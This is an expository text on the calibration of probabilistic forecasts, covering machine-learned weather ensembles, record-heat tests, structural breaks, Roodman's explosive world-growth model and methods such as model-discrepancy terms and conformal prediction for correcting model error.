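During training, the network produces two members, x₁ and x₂, for an outcome y that is already known. The score to be minimised at each location is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

The first part of the score increases with the members' distance from the outcome, and the second part decreases with their distance from each other. On average, the score is lowest when the members and the outcome come from the same distribution, so training favours calibration. But Alet and colleagues trained FGN on sequences of at most eight steps, or two days, so its calibration at longer horizons had to be tested. They trained it on data up to 2022 and tested it on 2023, and the ratio of spread to error was close to 1 at every horizon.

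Other learned models have given similar results:

- *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports a ratio within 4% of 1 from day 3 in forecasts for 2020. If the errors were normal and unbiased, this would mean that 90% intervals covered between 89% and 91% of outcomes. A version with six-hour steps had too much spread, with a ratio of up to 1.15 at day 3.
- In *FourCastNet 3* (2025), the ratio was also near 1 for 2020, though somewhat low for much of the first eight days. GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, mostly had too much spread.
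- The ensemble in *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) had too little spread at first and was close to calibrated by days 5 to 10.
- In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a calibrated ensemble's full range would have contained 96% of outcomes. The actual figure was between 94.5% and 96.9% at day 1, depending on the variable, and about 95% at day 10.

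Several of these models also had nearly flat rank histograms, although both tests can miss errors that offset one another, as they did in the Canadian ensemble. These records are still among the best of any fitted stochastic model, and the researchers obtained them without equations for atmospheric physics.

### Record-breaking heat

A model that learns from past weather may fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, using records for heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020. The learned models were generally more accurate than the European Centre's physics-based model in ordinary weather, but less accurate for records. They underestimated record heat, and the error was larger when the temperature exceeded the old record by more.

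Those learned models each gave a single forecast. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, objected that the comparison was unfair. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, whereas the physics-based model forecasts one possible course of the weather, which can be extreme. They therefore compared ensembles, using temperatures over land in 2022, forecast 12 to 120 hours ahead. They defined a record as any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

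| Ensemble | Records above every member | Observed records per forecast record, at 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| European Centre, physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| The same, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (operational GenCast) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (FGN) | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The middle column shows how often each ensemble missed a record completely, but it is not a fair test of calibration because it includes only cases in which a record occurred. The last column covers all cases and shows the number of records that occurred divided by the number expected from the forecast probabilities, which is 1 for a calibrated forecast. Records were 48% more common than the physics-based ensemble implied, while the number expected from each learned ensemble was nearly right. The statistical correction made complete misses much rarer but led to too many predicted records.

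The result depends partly on which temperature data the forecasts are judged against. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's operational estimate of each day's temperatures, which contained about 796,000 records. An alternative estimate from the same centre contained 623,000, and only 317,000 appeared in both. Judged against the alternative, the learned models lost most of their advantage, and at some horizons the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities for records. Judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, though they still missed about half of the records completely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

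This is good evidence that learned ensembles can forecast extreme heat at least as well as the physics-based ensemble of 2022, but weaker evidence that they can forecast temperatures beyond their training data. WeatherGen had also trained on operational data from 2016 to the end of 2021, so some of the "records" of 2022 may not have been new to it. Wessel and colleagues tested only one variable in one year, and they do not rule out problems with more extreme events.

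### When the level of a series breaks

Clements and Hendry have long argued that sudden shifts in the level of a series are a main cause of failed economic forecasts. Suppose a series varies independently around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, so its 90% interval is 10 ± 1.645. If the level jumps to 13, the old interval contains about 9% of later values.

Refitting the model corrects the interval only slowly. If the data include 50 values from before the break and ten from after it, the average of all 60 is 10.5 and the fitted standard deviation is 1.5. The new 90% interval still contains just under half of the outcomes.

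Castle and colleagues describe a faster remedy, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If the last value was 3 above its forecast, the next forecast goes up by 3. In the example, this restores 90% coverage one step after the break if the forecaster also widens the interval by 41%. The interval has to be this wide even in years without a break, because the adjusted forecast's error includes the noise in both the last value and the next one, which doubles its variance. Their revised M4 method adds only half of this correction and limits its size.

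One simulation imitated the yearly M4 series with random walks that have a 1% chance each year of an extra shock more than five times the usual standard deviation. Over six years, the chance of at least one such shock is about 6%. If a forecaster knows the size of the ordinary shocks but not that large ones occur, the large shocks alone reduce the coverage of a six-year 95% interval to between 91% and 92%. About three-quarters of series with 28 yearly observations would contain no large shock, so the forecaster would usually see no sign of them in the data.

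### Causes outside the model

Intervals also fail when the forecaster leaves out something that can affect the outcome. The UN's high and low variants differed only in fertility, so they made no allowance for unexpected deaths or migration, and both started from the same estimate of the current population. Starting estimates were often wrong. In past projections by the UN and the World Bank, the average error in a country's fertility was 0.34 children per woman in the starting period. This helps to explain why the regional ranges did worst at five years, when the variants had had little time to move apart.

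The Bank of England based its assumed paths for energy prices, exchange rates and interest rates on financial markets. After Russia invaded Ukraine, energy prices rose far above the assumed path. The Bank estimates that this gap accounted for about half of the peak inflation error and other global factors for most of the rest. A fan chart includes such an event only if someone gives it a probability beforehand.

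These shocks cannot fully explain why inflation then stayed high for longer than forecast. Kanngiesser and Willems, in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, found signs of error in the equations themselves. Since 2011, the forecasts had tended to underestimate the effect of real wage growth on inflation. They also understated the link between inflation and the strength of the economy. The Economics Observatory thinks the Bank relied too much on the assumption that people would keep expecting low inflation.

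Only three of the 26 models used to forecast COVID-19 cases allowed for people changing their behaviour over the next few weeks. The models also had no reliable early signal of a new wave. Lopez and colleagues found that the naive baseline beat most teams when cases were rising or falling because its intervals were wider.

### Choosing a model on the same data

Chatfield warned in 1995 that forecasters often search through many models, choose the one that fits best, and then compute its intervals as if they had known the model in advance. The chosen model usually fits well partly by luck, so its residuals are too small and its intervals too narrow.

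Suppose a forecaster has 30 observations of pure noise and 20 candidate variables unrelated to them. The variable that fits best will typically appear to explain about 15% of the variance. The usual formula for a regression on that variable gives a 90% interval that contains only about 86% of new outcomes. If the forecaster had chosen the variable before seeing the data, the interval would have contained 90% of them, even though the variable is useless.

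The automatic functions behind the M3 figures also choose a model for each series and then compute intervals as if that choice were certain. Ignoring the uncertainty in that choice probably explains part of the shortfall in coverage, but the figures do not separate its effect from those of level breaks and parameter uncertainty. It may also partly explain why Makridakis found in 1987 that coverage was good on fitted data but poor on forecasts.

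As a usual precaution, Alet and colleagues chose FGN's design by comparing candidates on the weather of 2022, then reported results for 2023. The test on record heat in 2022 was therefore not completely independent of FGN's design choice. However, they had not chosen the design for its performance on heat records, and WeatherGen, which came from an earlier model, was similarly well calibrated.

### How many tests does a record contain?

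A coverage table may include thousands of forecasts but few independent events. Suppose a forecaster issues correct 90% intervals for 100 countries, and half the variance of each country's error comes from a shock they all share. In a year when the shared shock is zero, about 98% of the intervals contain the outcome. When it is two standard deviations from zero, only about 63% do. The intervals are equally good in both years, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of their long-run coverage.

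If n errors have the same variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The National Research Council found a median correlation of 0.29 between regional errors in the UN forecasts of 1950 to 1965. If every pair of its seven regions had that correlation, the average of the seven errors would vary as much as the average of 2.6 independent errors. For forecasts from 1970 onwards, the median correlation was 0.08, which by the same calculation gives 4.7 independent errors. The projections also overlap in time. The years from 1965 to 1995 can fit only one 20-year period without overlap, however many rounds of projections the UN published.

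The inflation forecasts of 2021 and 2022 also provide few independent tests. Goodhart and Pradhan point out that the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England all made large errors. But the pandemic and the war in Ukraine affected all three economies, so these errors are closer to one bad result than to three. The Bank of England's successive forecasts of peak inflation are not separate tests either, because they all missed the same rise in prices.

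For COVID-19, Cramer and colleagues evaluated 14,260 combined forecasts, but these covered only a few national waves, and up to four of them predicted the same week's deaths in the same state. If the whole period amounts to five independent tests, intervals with a true coverage of 70% would contain the outcome in all five about 17% of the time. Five successes would therefore be only modest evidence that a stated coverage of 95% is correct.

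The M4 competition is better in this respect because its series end at different, undisclosed dates, so a recession would not affect the same step of every forecast. But Castle and colleagues still found that coverage varied between test periods, perhaps more than they had expected. Weather forecasters have the most independent outcomes to test against, because the weather changes within days and distant regions have largely separate weather. This advantage is smaller for record heat. One heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring grid points, so the 796,000 records of 2022 represent far fewer independent events.

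## What does the spread mean when the model is highly abstract?

There is only one world economy, so its history offers even fewer independent tests than the records of heatwaves or pandemics. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a stochastic model to 12,000 years of world output. The model reduces the economy to a single variable whose growth rate depends on its size. In almost all the simulated futures, output becomes infinite within a few decades. No real economy can do that, so the spread of these futures can't literally be the range of what may happen. Philosophers and forecasters have proposed several other ways to interpret the results of such a simplified model.

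### One variable that drives its own growth

Gross world product is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 prices. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took millennia. Roodman wanted an equation in which growth could speed up like this:

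dY = (s·Y¹⁺ᴮ + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y¹⁺ᴮ)·dW

Y is output in billions of dollars, dt is a very short time step, and dW is a random shock with mean zero and variance dt. The term with s represents growth from reinvested output, and the term with δ, which is slightly negative, represents steady losses such as forgotten knowledge. If B is zero, output grows exponentially apart from the shocks. If B is positive, a larger economy grows by a larger percentage each year. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

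In economic theory, B can be positive because everyone can use a new idea at once. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a less technical account, gives an example with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. Doubling the first three doubles output. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples, which leaves four times as much to reinvest. Output rises from 1 to 4 in the first generation and to 36 in the second.

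Without shocks, the fitted equation gives growth of 0.016% a year in 10,000 BCE, 0.4% in 1700 and 7% in 2019. The growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, so the equation produces what Roodman calls an explosion, in which output becomes infinite.

He simulated 10,000 paths starting in 10,000 BCE and another 10,000 starting in 2019, and gave each path its own parameters to reflect uncertainty about their values. The real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the first set. This is weaker support for the model than it may seem, because he had fitted the parameters to that same series.

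Starting from 2019, the model's median date for an explosion in output is 2047, ±16 years. The ±16 is a 95% range for the estimated median and doesn't include the effect of future shocks. Even if the fitted parameters were exactly right, shocks would still spread the dates, with 90% of explosions falling between about 2039 and 2059 by Roodman's formula. Under the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

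The simulations do "not incorporate uncertainty about the correct structure of the model," according to a note accompanying them, so the 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of no explosion tells us almost nothing about the world. If there is a 1% chance that the equation is wrong in a way that rules out an explosion, the chance of no explosion is at least 1%, whatever the model's figure. That figure also depends on the data used. Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data, which differed in whether they included estimates from before 10,000 BCE and how many observations they used after 1950. The odds ranged from 1 in 10⁴³ to 1 in 10¹⁵³, and the median explosion dates from 2041 to 2073.

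### Fourteen forecasts of the past

Roodman checked the model against history at 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths from the previous observation, and found the percentile at which actual output fell. Output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile. That result alone is weak evidence against the model, since 14 correct forecasts would include at least one outcome that high about half the time. But output in 1870 and 1913 also exceeded the 90th percentile, and all four outcomes since 1990 fell at low percentiles.

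If the model were correct, each percentile would be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the others. The chance that the percentiles at three given neighbouring dates are all above 90 would be 0.1³, or 0.1%. A run of three can start at any of the first 12 dates, so the chance of at least one such run is at most 12 × 0.1%, or 1.2%.

This calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it tests a pattern someone chose after seeing the results. Three values in a row below the 10th percentile would have been just as striking, and including that possibility raises the limit to 2.4%. Many other patterns could also have stood out. However, Roodman also applied a standard test for correlation between successive percentiles, using a fit to the whole series. This test doesn't involve picking out a run, and a correct model would fail it this badly only 0.7%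 of the time, so the misfit is probably real.

The percentiles passed a test of whether they were spread evenly overall, but the high values of the industrial era and the low recent ones partly offset each other, much as the errors in the Canadian weather ensemble did. Roodman also suspects that 35 observations were too few for the test to detect a problem.

The low recent values matter most for the forecast. The fitted equation gives growth of 7% in 2019, but output grew by an average of 3.6% a year from 2010 to 2019. On the model's median path, output in 2026 would be about two-thirds higher than in 2019, whereas growth of 3% a year would have raised it by 23%.

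Even growth that slow would not count heavily against the model, which gives it a probability of about one in six because the fitted shocks are very large. In 2019 they have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points of growth a year, whereas actual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. The spread partly reflects Roodman's decision to tie the size of the shocks to the growth terms so that he could solve the equation exactly. He warned that this might misstate the randomness in history.

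### The doomsday of November 2026

An older projection of the same kind can be checked against more years of data. In 1960, the cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the past two thousand years. Their equation also made the growth rate rise with population size, and it implied that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They gave the date a margin of error of about 5.5 years, though Roodman thinks they chose a Friday the 13th as a joke.

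Their formula takes the number of years left until doomsday, raises it to the power 0.99, and divides 179 billion by the result. The table compares the formula's values with the population figures in Roodman's series.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |

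For three decades the projection looked too low, if anything. In 1987 Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the projection in 1994.

The failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. By the late 1970s, population was growing more slowly than the formula predicted. Population stayed above the curve until the 1990s only because it was already above it when growth slowed. Someone who compared only the totals would have noticed the failure about 20 years late.

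The main cause was a fall in births, from about 5.0 per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. The stated margin of error reflected how closely the curve fitted the old population estimates. It could not allow for a change in family size, because the formula's only variable was the number of people.

*End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post about the projection, suggests that the model should have included finite resources. That would have been a sensible addition, but shortages don't explain well why births fell while living standards were rising in much of the world. A critic in 1960 who saw that the model was too simple could easily have added the wrong variable.

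### How good are the ancient data?

Roodman's model also depends on estimates of output for times when nobody measured it. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence for the idea that growth has sped up in proportion to the size of the economy since the start of farming. He found most of the data from before modern times extremely unreliable. The economist Michael Kremer popularized the idea in 1993, but as far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from a single speculative paragraph in an older historical atlas. Roodman took his figures for those years from the same atlas.

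Some of the series is based more on assumption than on data. To fill gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

Revising one uncertain estimate can remove almost all of the early acceleration in Roodman's series. Output in the series grows by 0.039% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.083% a year from then to 1500, so the growth rate roughly doubles. If output in the year 1 was 75% higher than the estimate, the two rates become 0.045% and 0.046%. An error of 75% is at the edge of the uncertainty range Roodman used for that date.

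Roodman tested how errors in the early data would affect the forecast by moving all the figures up or down together, with the largest shifts in the earliest years. The median explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050, which suggests that it depends mainly on the more recent data. The test gives less support to the claim that a single curve describes all 12,000 years, because it did not vary individual estimates separately.

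Garfinkel thinks a one-off rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a single accelerating curve. If so, the past gives much less reason to expect another rise. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepted most of the criticism of the ancient data but replied that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, when the data are better. The commenter also argued that a model with separate eras needs more parameters, so we should expect it to fit better even if it is wrong.

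In another comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and thought it quite possible that all such episodes are behind us. But he pointed out that an episodic model does not necessarily forecast less extreme growth. The economist Robin Hanson had fitted one in 2000, and his extrapolation from past episodes suggested that in the next one, output would double within days or weeks. *A note on historical economic growth*, a later post on the blog Cold Takes, called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the accelerating pattern.

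### What abstraction removes

Models, like maps, are useful because they omit detail. *Scientific Uncertainty* (Bradley, 2011) illustrates this with Jorge Luis Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it shows, which later generations found useless. But when a model omits a variable, its forecasts also exclude any future in which that variable makes a difference.

Roodman's equation describes the world only by its current output. Two worlds with the same output in 2019 have the same distribution of futures, even if families are large in one and small in the other. Plagues, wars, inventions and changes in birth rates can enter only as random shocks, and past data determine the size of those shocks. The spread therefore measures how much histories would vary in a world where only output matters and the rule for its growth never changes.

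A simpler case shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a country's output has grown by about 3% a year for 100 years, 2 points of it from population growth and 1 from productivity growth. A forecaster fits a random walk with drift to the logarithm of total output, and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 2 points. The central forecast for 50 years ahead is 150 points above today's level. The 90% interval around it is ±28.5 points, including uncertainty about the drift, as in the first section's table.

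If population stops growing just after the last observation, output will rise by only about 50 points. The forecast will then be too high by 100 points, more than three times the half-width of the interval. A forecaster who modelled population separately could simulate a range of dates for the end of its growth, but the one-variable model contains no such date. A lower drift would have the same effect, but the past data appear to rule out a drift as low as 1%.

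Roodman also experimented with models that have several inputs. When technology grows at a fixed rate set outside the model, the economy can settle into steady growth. When output affects technology and every other input, output usually either explodes or decays. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, and output took off, then collapsed to zero as the resources ran down. Whether the model economy grows steadily, explodes or collapses can depend on how technology or resources are modeled, yet practically every path simulated from 2019 with the one-variable model explodes.

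The forecast also depends on which variable is modelled. When Roodman fitted the same equation to other series, the median explosion date was 2175 for world population and 2028 for output per person. These dates cannot all be right, because world output is population times output per person and cannot stay finite until 2047 if output per person becomes infinite in 2028. Roodman warned that the equation suits these two series less well than it suits total output. Even so, the spread of dates from each fit leaves out doubt about which variable to model.

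### Should anyone use the results as probabilities?

The most direct reading takes the model's percentages at face value. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching at least 30% a year by 2043, and considers whether to trust this over the usual extrapolations of about 3% or less. Such percentages have a practical use, since long-term policymakers need to know how much weight to give extreme outcomes. For example, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, produced probabilistic growth projections to 2100 from a statistical model and a survey of experts. Their results suggested a more than 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in the most severe climate scenario available.

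Roodman's case for looking at the long record comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They found that people forecast better when they also consider how similar cases turned out, rather than only the details of the present one. An economist who looks only at recent decades may well underestimate the chance of a large change.

The spread of the simulated futures can't be read as probabilities, because that would require that the real outcome could be one of them. By 2060, about 95% of the futures simulated with the fitted parameters contain infinite output. Real output will be finite, so the real outcome is not exchangeable with the simulated ones.

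A forecaster could instead give the model a small weight alongside other models. With a weight of 10% on Roodman's model and 90% on one in which growth never exceeds 3%, the chance of 30% growth by 2043 is 5%, and with a weight of 1% on Roodman's model it is 0.5%. The answer depends mostly on the weight, which has to come from outside both models. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman noted that even a tiny weight on his model makes the expected value of future output infinite. This is a reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, but the infinite average comes entirely from outcomes that cannot occur.

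### Purposes, possibilities and judgement

The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued that scientists should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Roodman's model seems adequate for testing whether output could have grown at a constant average rate throughout history, which the data strongly contradict. It also helps show that the 19th century's departure from a smooth trend was more than ordinary random variation. A reader can accept both conclusions without believing the model's date of 2047.

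This approach helps least with forecasting, the purpose that interests most readers. To know that the model is adequate for forecasting the 2040s, we would need to know that nothing it omits will matter by then. Nobody has a set of past forecasts of this kind to check. The 14 tests are the closest substitute, and their results are evidence against the model.

Two other philosophers, Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav, have defended treating the results of some climate models as possibilities, without assigning them probabilities. For Roodman's model, this would mean treating very fast growth as possible and asking whether a policy would still work if it happened. The 95% of simulated futures that explode by 2060 would then show only what a single one would, that such growth is possible. This approach avoids the false precision of a probability like 1 in 10⁶⁹.

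A simulation may not be enough to show that something is possible. Betz has discussed this problem for climate models, which rest on assumptions that scientists know to be false. In Roodman's equation, energy and materials are unlimited and new ideas spread instantly. A run with 30% growth shows only that such growth is possible if those assumptions hold. To show that it is possible in the real world, someone has to describe how it could happen. Roodman suggests artificial intelligence as the most plausible route, but that argument does not come from the equation. The simulated outcomes are also an incomplete list of possibilities, because they practically exclude a lasting collapse.

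*Escape from Model-Land* (2019), by Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith, gives expert judgement a larger role. They call the imaginary world in which a model is perfect "model-land". Forecasters can leave it by comparing many forecasts with outcomes, as weather services do. When they can't do that, experts have to judge how the model's results relate to the real world. An expert might lower the chance of an explosion because growth has been slow since 1990, or widen the range because the model contains no wars or resource limits.

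Experts can consider evidence that the model ignores, but their judgement is even harder to test than the model. Garfinkel and Roodman both studied the long history of growth closely, but disagreed about how strongly it supports a single accelerating curve. The record of expert judgement over shorter horizons is also discouraging, as the United Nations' judgemental population ranges showed.

Roodman recommends reading the results "directionally", as a sign that the world economy tends to diverge from steady growth. Output might rise enormously or collapse. His approach is closest to Thompson and Smith's, because he treats the simulations as a stimulus to the imagination and combines them with other knowledge. He also goes further than listing possibilities, since he expects some kind of economic explosion if the long-run pattern continues.

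This reading is weak because the direction depends on the model's structure as much as the date does. Collapse has almost no probability in the fitted model, so the warning about it comes from the separate simulation with natural resources. The instability comes largely from assuming that output affects every input, including technology. Roodman makes the same criticism of conventional growth models, in which steady growth follows from assuming that technology improves at a constant rate. Choosing between these assumptions would require evidence about what drives invention and family size, which a model whose only variable is total output cannot provide.

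## Can a forecast be corrected for error in the model itself?

A forecaster who can't find the right equations can still try to estimate how wrong the existing ones are, then shift or widen the forecast accordingly. There are several ways to do this, each of which replaces the assumption that the model is correct with another assumption.

### A term for the model's error

Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), proposed adding the error to the equation as a separate unknown:

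observation = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here f is the computer model, x describes the conditions and θ stands for the parameters. The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between the real system and the model at its best parameter values. This curve is unknown, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over curves in which neighbouring points tend to have similar values. They then used the data to update the parameters and the discrepancy together.

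O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrated the method with a simple machine that he and Brynjarsdóttir had studied the year before. In the model, effort x produces work βx, but friction in the real machine takes a growing share, so the actual work is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The parameter β still has a physical meaning, because at very low effort the real machine converts effort into work at a rate of 0.65. Fitting the line without a discrepancy term gave the following estimates of β, with standard errors in brackets.

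| Range of effort in the data | 11 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

The estimates converge to the parameter value that fits the data best, which is not the true value and depends on where the data lie. With 91 observations between 2 and 6, the estimate is 17 standard errors from the true value.

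Suppose a forecaster uses the 91 observations at efforts from 0.1 to 4 to predict the work at an effort of 6. The fitted line gives a 90% interval of 3.31 to 3.54, excluding measurement noise, but the real machine does 3.0. Using the true β would give 0.65 × 6 = 3.9, which is even further off, because the true value helps only if the forecaster also has the right discrepancy.

Adding a discrepancy that was equally likely to be positive or negative made the posterior for β much wider. More data no longer narrowed the posterior around a wrong value, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Forecasts of the work at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were good and improved with more observations. More observations didn't help at an effort of 6, outside that range.

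We can't separate the parameter β from the discrepancy using the data, because every value of β has a discrepancy that makes the fit perfect. At an effort of 4, the real machine does 2.17 units of work, which matches both a β of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 and a β of 0.50 with a discrepancy of +0.17. Far from the data, the estimated discrepancy returns to zero on average, so the central forecast returns to the fitted line. With β near 0.57, that line predicts about 11 units of work at an effort of 20, but the real machine does 6.5.

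O'Hagan and Brynjarsdóttir then built in some knowledge of friction. They required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the discrepancy to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reports that this version estimates β well, but notes that such precise conditions on the slopes are hard to obtain and proposes using rougher knowledge. With unlimited data, requiring the discrepancy to average zero over efforts from 0.2 to 4 gives a β of 0.57, and requiring this only from 0.2 to 1, where there is little friction, gives 0.63.

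Knowing the discrepancy between the model and the real system within the range of the data is still not enough for extrapolation. In an example from *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026), two methods fit well between 0 and 1, where there are data, but one stays closer to the real system on either side of that range. A forecaster with only the data could not have told which method to trust outside that range.

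The method is more useful when the forecast stays within the tested conditions. *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014) applied a related method to a simulation of gas bubbling through a bed of particles. The discrepancy was about 0.05 kilopascals, or 7% of the 0.72-kilopascal pressure drop, which was small enough for practical use.

### Several models, or several versions of one

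Another approach is to give the ensemble members different equations. *Addressing model uncertainty in seasonal and annual dynamical ensemble forecasts* (Doblas-Reyes, Weisheimer and colleagues, 2009) compared three ways of doing this in forecasts of the seasons from 1991 to 2001.

| Method | How the members differ | Assumption about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-model | Five models from four institutes | The real climate differs from the models about as much as they differ from one another |
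| Perturbed parameters | Nine versions of one model, with 29 uncertain parameters varied | Some setting of the parameters behaves like the real climate |
| Stochastic physics | One model, with random energy added at each time step | The missing small-scale processes act like these random disturbances |

The full multi-model ensemble had 45 members, but most comparisons used a nine-member version to match the size of the other two ensembles. The three ensembles performed similarly overall, and where differences were significant, they were typically between 5% and 20%. The multi-model ensemble did best for seasonal forecasts less than five months ahead, while the perturbed-parameter ensemble more often did best beyond four months.

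The ensembles differed more in their spread. For sea temperatures in the central tropical Pacific, the multi-model spread matched the forecast error for about six months, whereas the other two ensembles had too little spread throughout. In forecasts from May 1997, before the strongest El Niño of the century, some members of the multi-model and perturbed-parameter ensembles predicted the warming of almost 3°C that followed. The stochastic-physics ensemble also predicted warming, but its spread was too narrow to include the outcome.

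These results don't isolate the effects of the three methods, because each ensemble used different underlying models. The researchers removed each model's average error using the re-forecasts themselves, which is only possible when past outcomes are available. They caution that a match between spread and error doesn't show that the same processes cause both.

The multi-model assumption is doubtful when the models share ancestors. Two of the five models in this comparison were based on the British model HadCM3, and the atmospheric parts of two others came from a common body of code. Write each model's error as c + u, where all the models share c and each has its own u. Let their variances be C and V. The shared error moves every model in the same direction, so it adds nothing to their disagreement, which reveals only V. But it stays in the average of n models, whose error has a variance of

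C + V/n.

Suppose n models share an error with variance C, and each also has an independent error with variance V. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of C + V/n. A forecaster who treats the real system like one more model will state a variance of V + V/n. This is right if C equals V, in which case the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. If common ancestry makes C four times as large as V, the correlation is 0.8. With 12 models, the forecaster then states a variance of 1.08V when the true one is 4.08V, and the 90% intervals cover about 60% of outcomes. Adding more models from the same family would not raise the coverage, which would settle at about 59%.

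### Learning from past errors

A forecaster with a record of outcomes can correct a model's forecast intervals without knowing why the model is wrong. The simplest way is to widen the intervals until they would have covered the intended share of past cases. Conformal prediction is a version of this with an exact coverage guarantee.

The forecaster fits a model, then collects the sizes of its errors in n cases that the fit did not use. Suppose these n errors and the next one are exchangeable. By the same counting argument as for ensemble members, the next error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is no larger than the k-th smallest past error exactly when its rank is at most k, so

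P(next error ≤ k-th smallest past error) = k/(n + 1).

With 99 past errors, the forecaster takes the 90th smallest and extends the interval that far on each side of the forecast. If no errors are tied, the coverage is then exactly 90%, however bad the model is. A bad model only makes the interval wider. A 90% interval needs at least nine past errors, and with nine it extends as far as the largest of them.

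Castle and colleagues used a similar idea for their M4 intervals. However, this kind of guarantee holds only on average across all cases. For the earlier mixture of calm and volatile cases, the conformal interval is about ±1.92, which covers nearly all the calm cases but only 80% of the volatile ones.

Exchangeability replaces the assumption that the model is correct, and it fails when the process changes. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors was 1 in the past and doubles just before the next forecast. The 90% interval is still about ±1.645, so it now covers only 59% of outcomes. If the forecaster always uses the latest 99 errors, coverage is about 81% after 50 new outcomes, because half of those errors come from the old conditions. Using only the latest 19 errors would speed up the recovery, but the coverage of a particular interval would then typically differ from 90% by about 6.5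 percentage points even when nothing has changed, compared with 3 points for 99 errors.

There is a rule that needs no exchangeability. After each miss, the forecaster adds 0.9 to the half-width of the interval, and after each success subtracts 0.1. After N forecasts with M misses, the half-width has changed by

0.9M − 0.1(N − M) = M − 0.1N.

If the errors have an upper limit, the half-width stays within a fixed range, so the share of misses must approach 10% whatever the process does. But a forecaster can achieve this without knowing anything about the process, as Foster and Vohra's does. The misses may also cluster just after the process changes, when people most need the forecast.

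All of these methods need outcomes at the horizon being forecast. A record of 100 steps, for example, gives ten separate ten-step errors, which are barely enough for a 90% interval.

### Fitting the model for prediction

Statisticians can also change how they fit the model to the data, whereas the other corrections leave the model's posterior alone or add something to the model. The simplest change is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, so that each observation counts for less and the posterior is wider. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* describes this method, which Grünwald and van Ommen recommended.

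For the half-day rain model, the stated variance of the parameter was 8.8/11.8 of the correct value, so a w of 0.75 would correct it. The posterior would then have the right width around the best-fitting chance of 35%. But with enough data the posterior would still narrow onto that value, and the model's forecasts would be as wrong as before. In models with several parameters, a single w generally can't correct the width for all of them.

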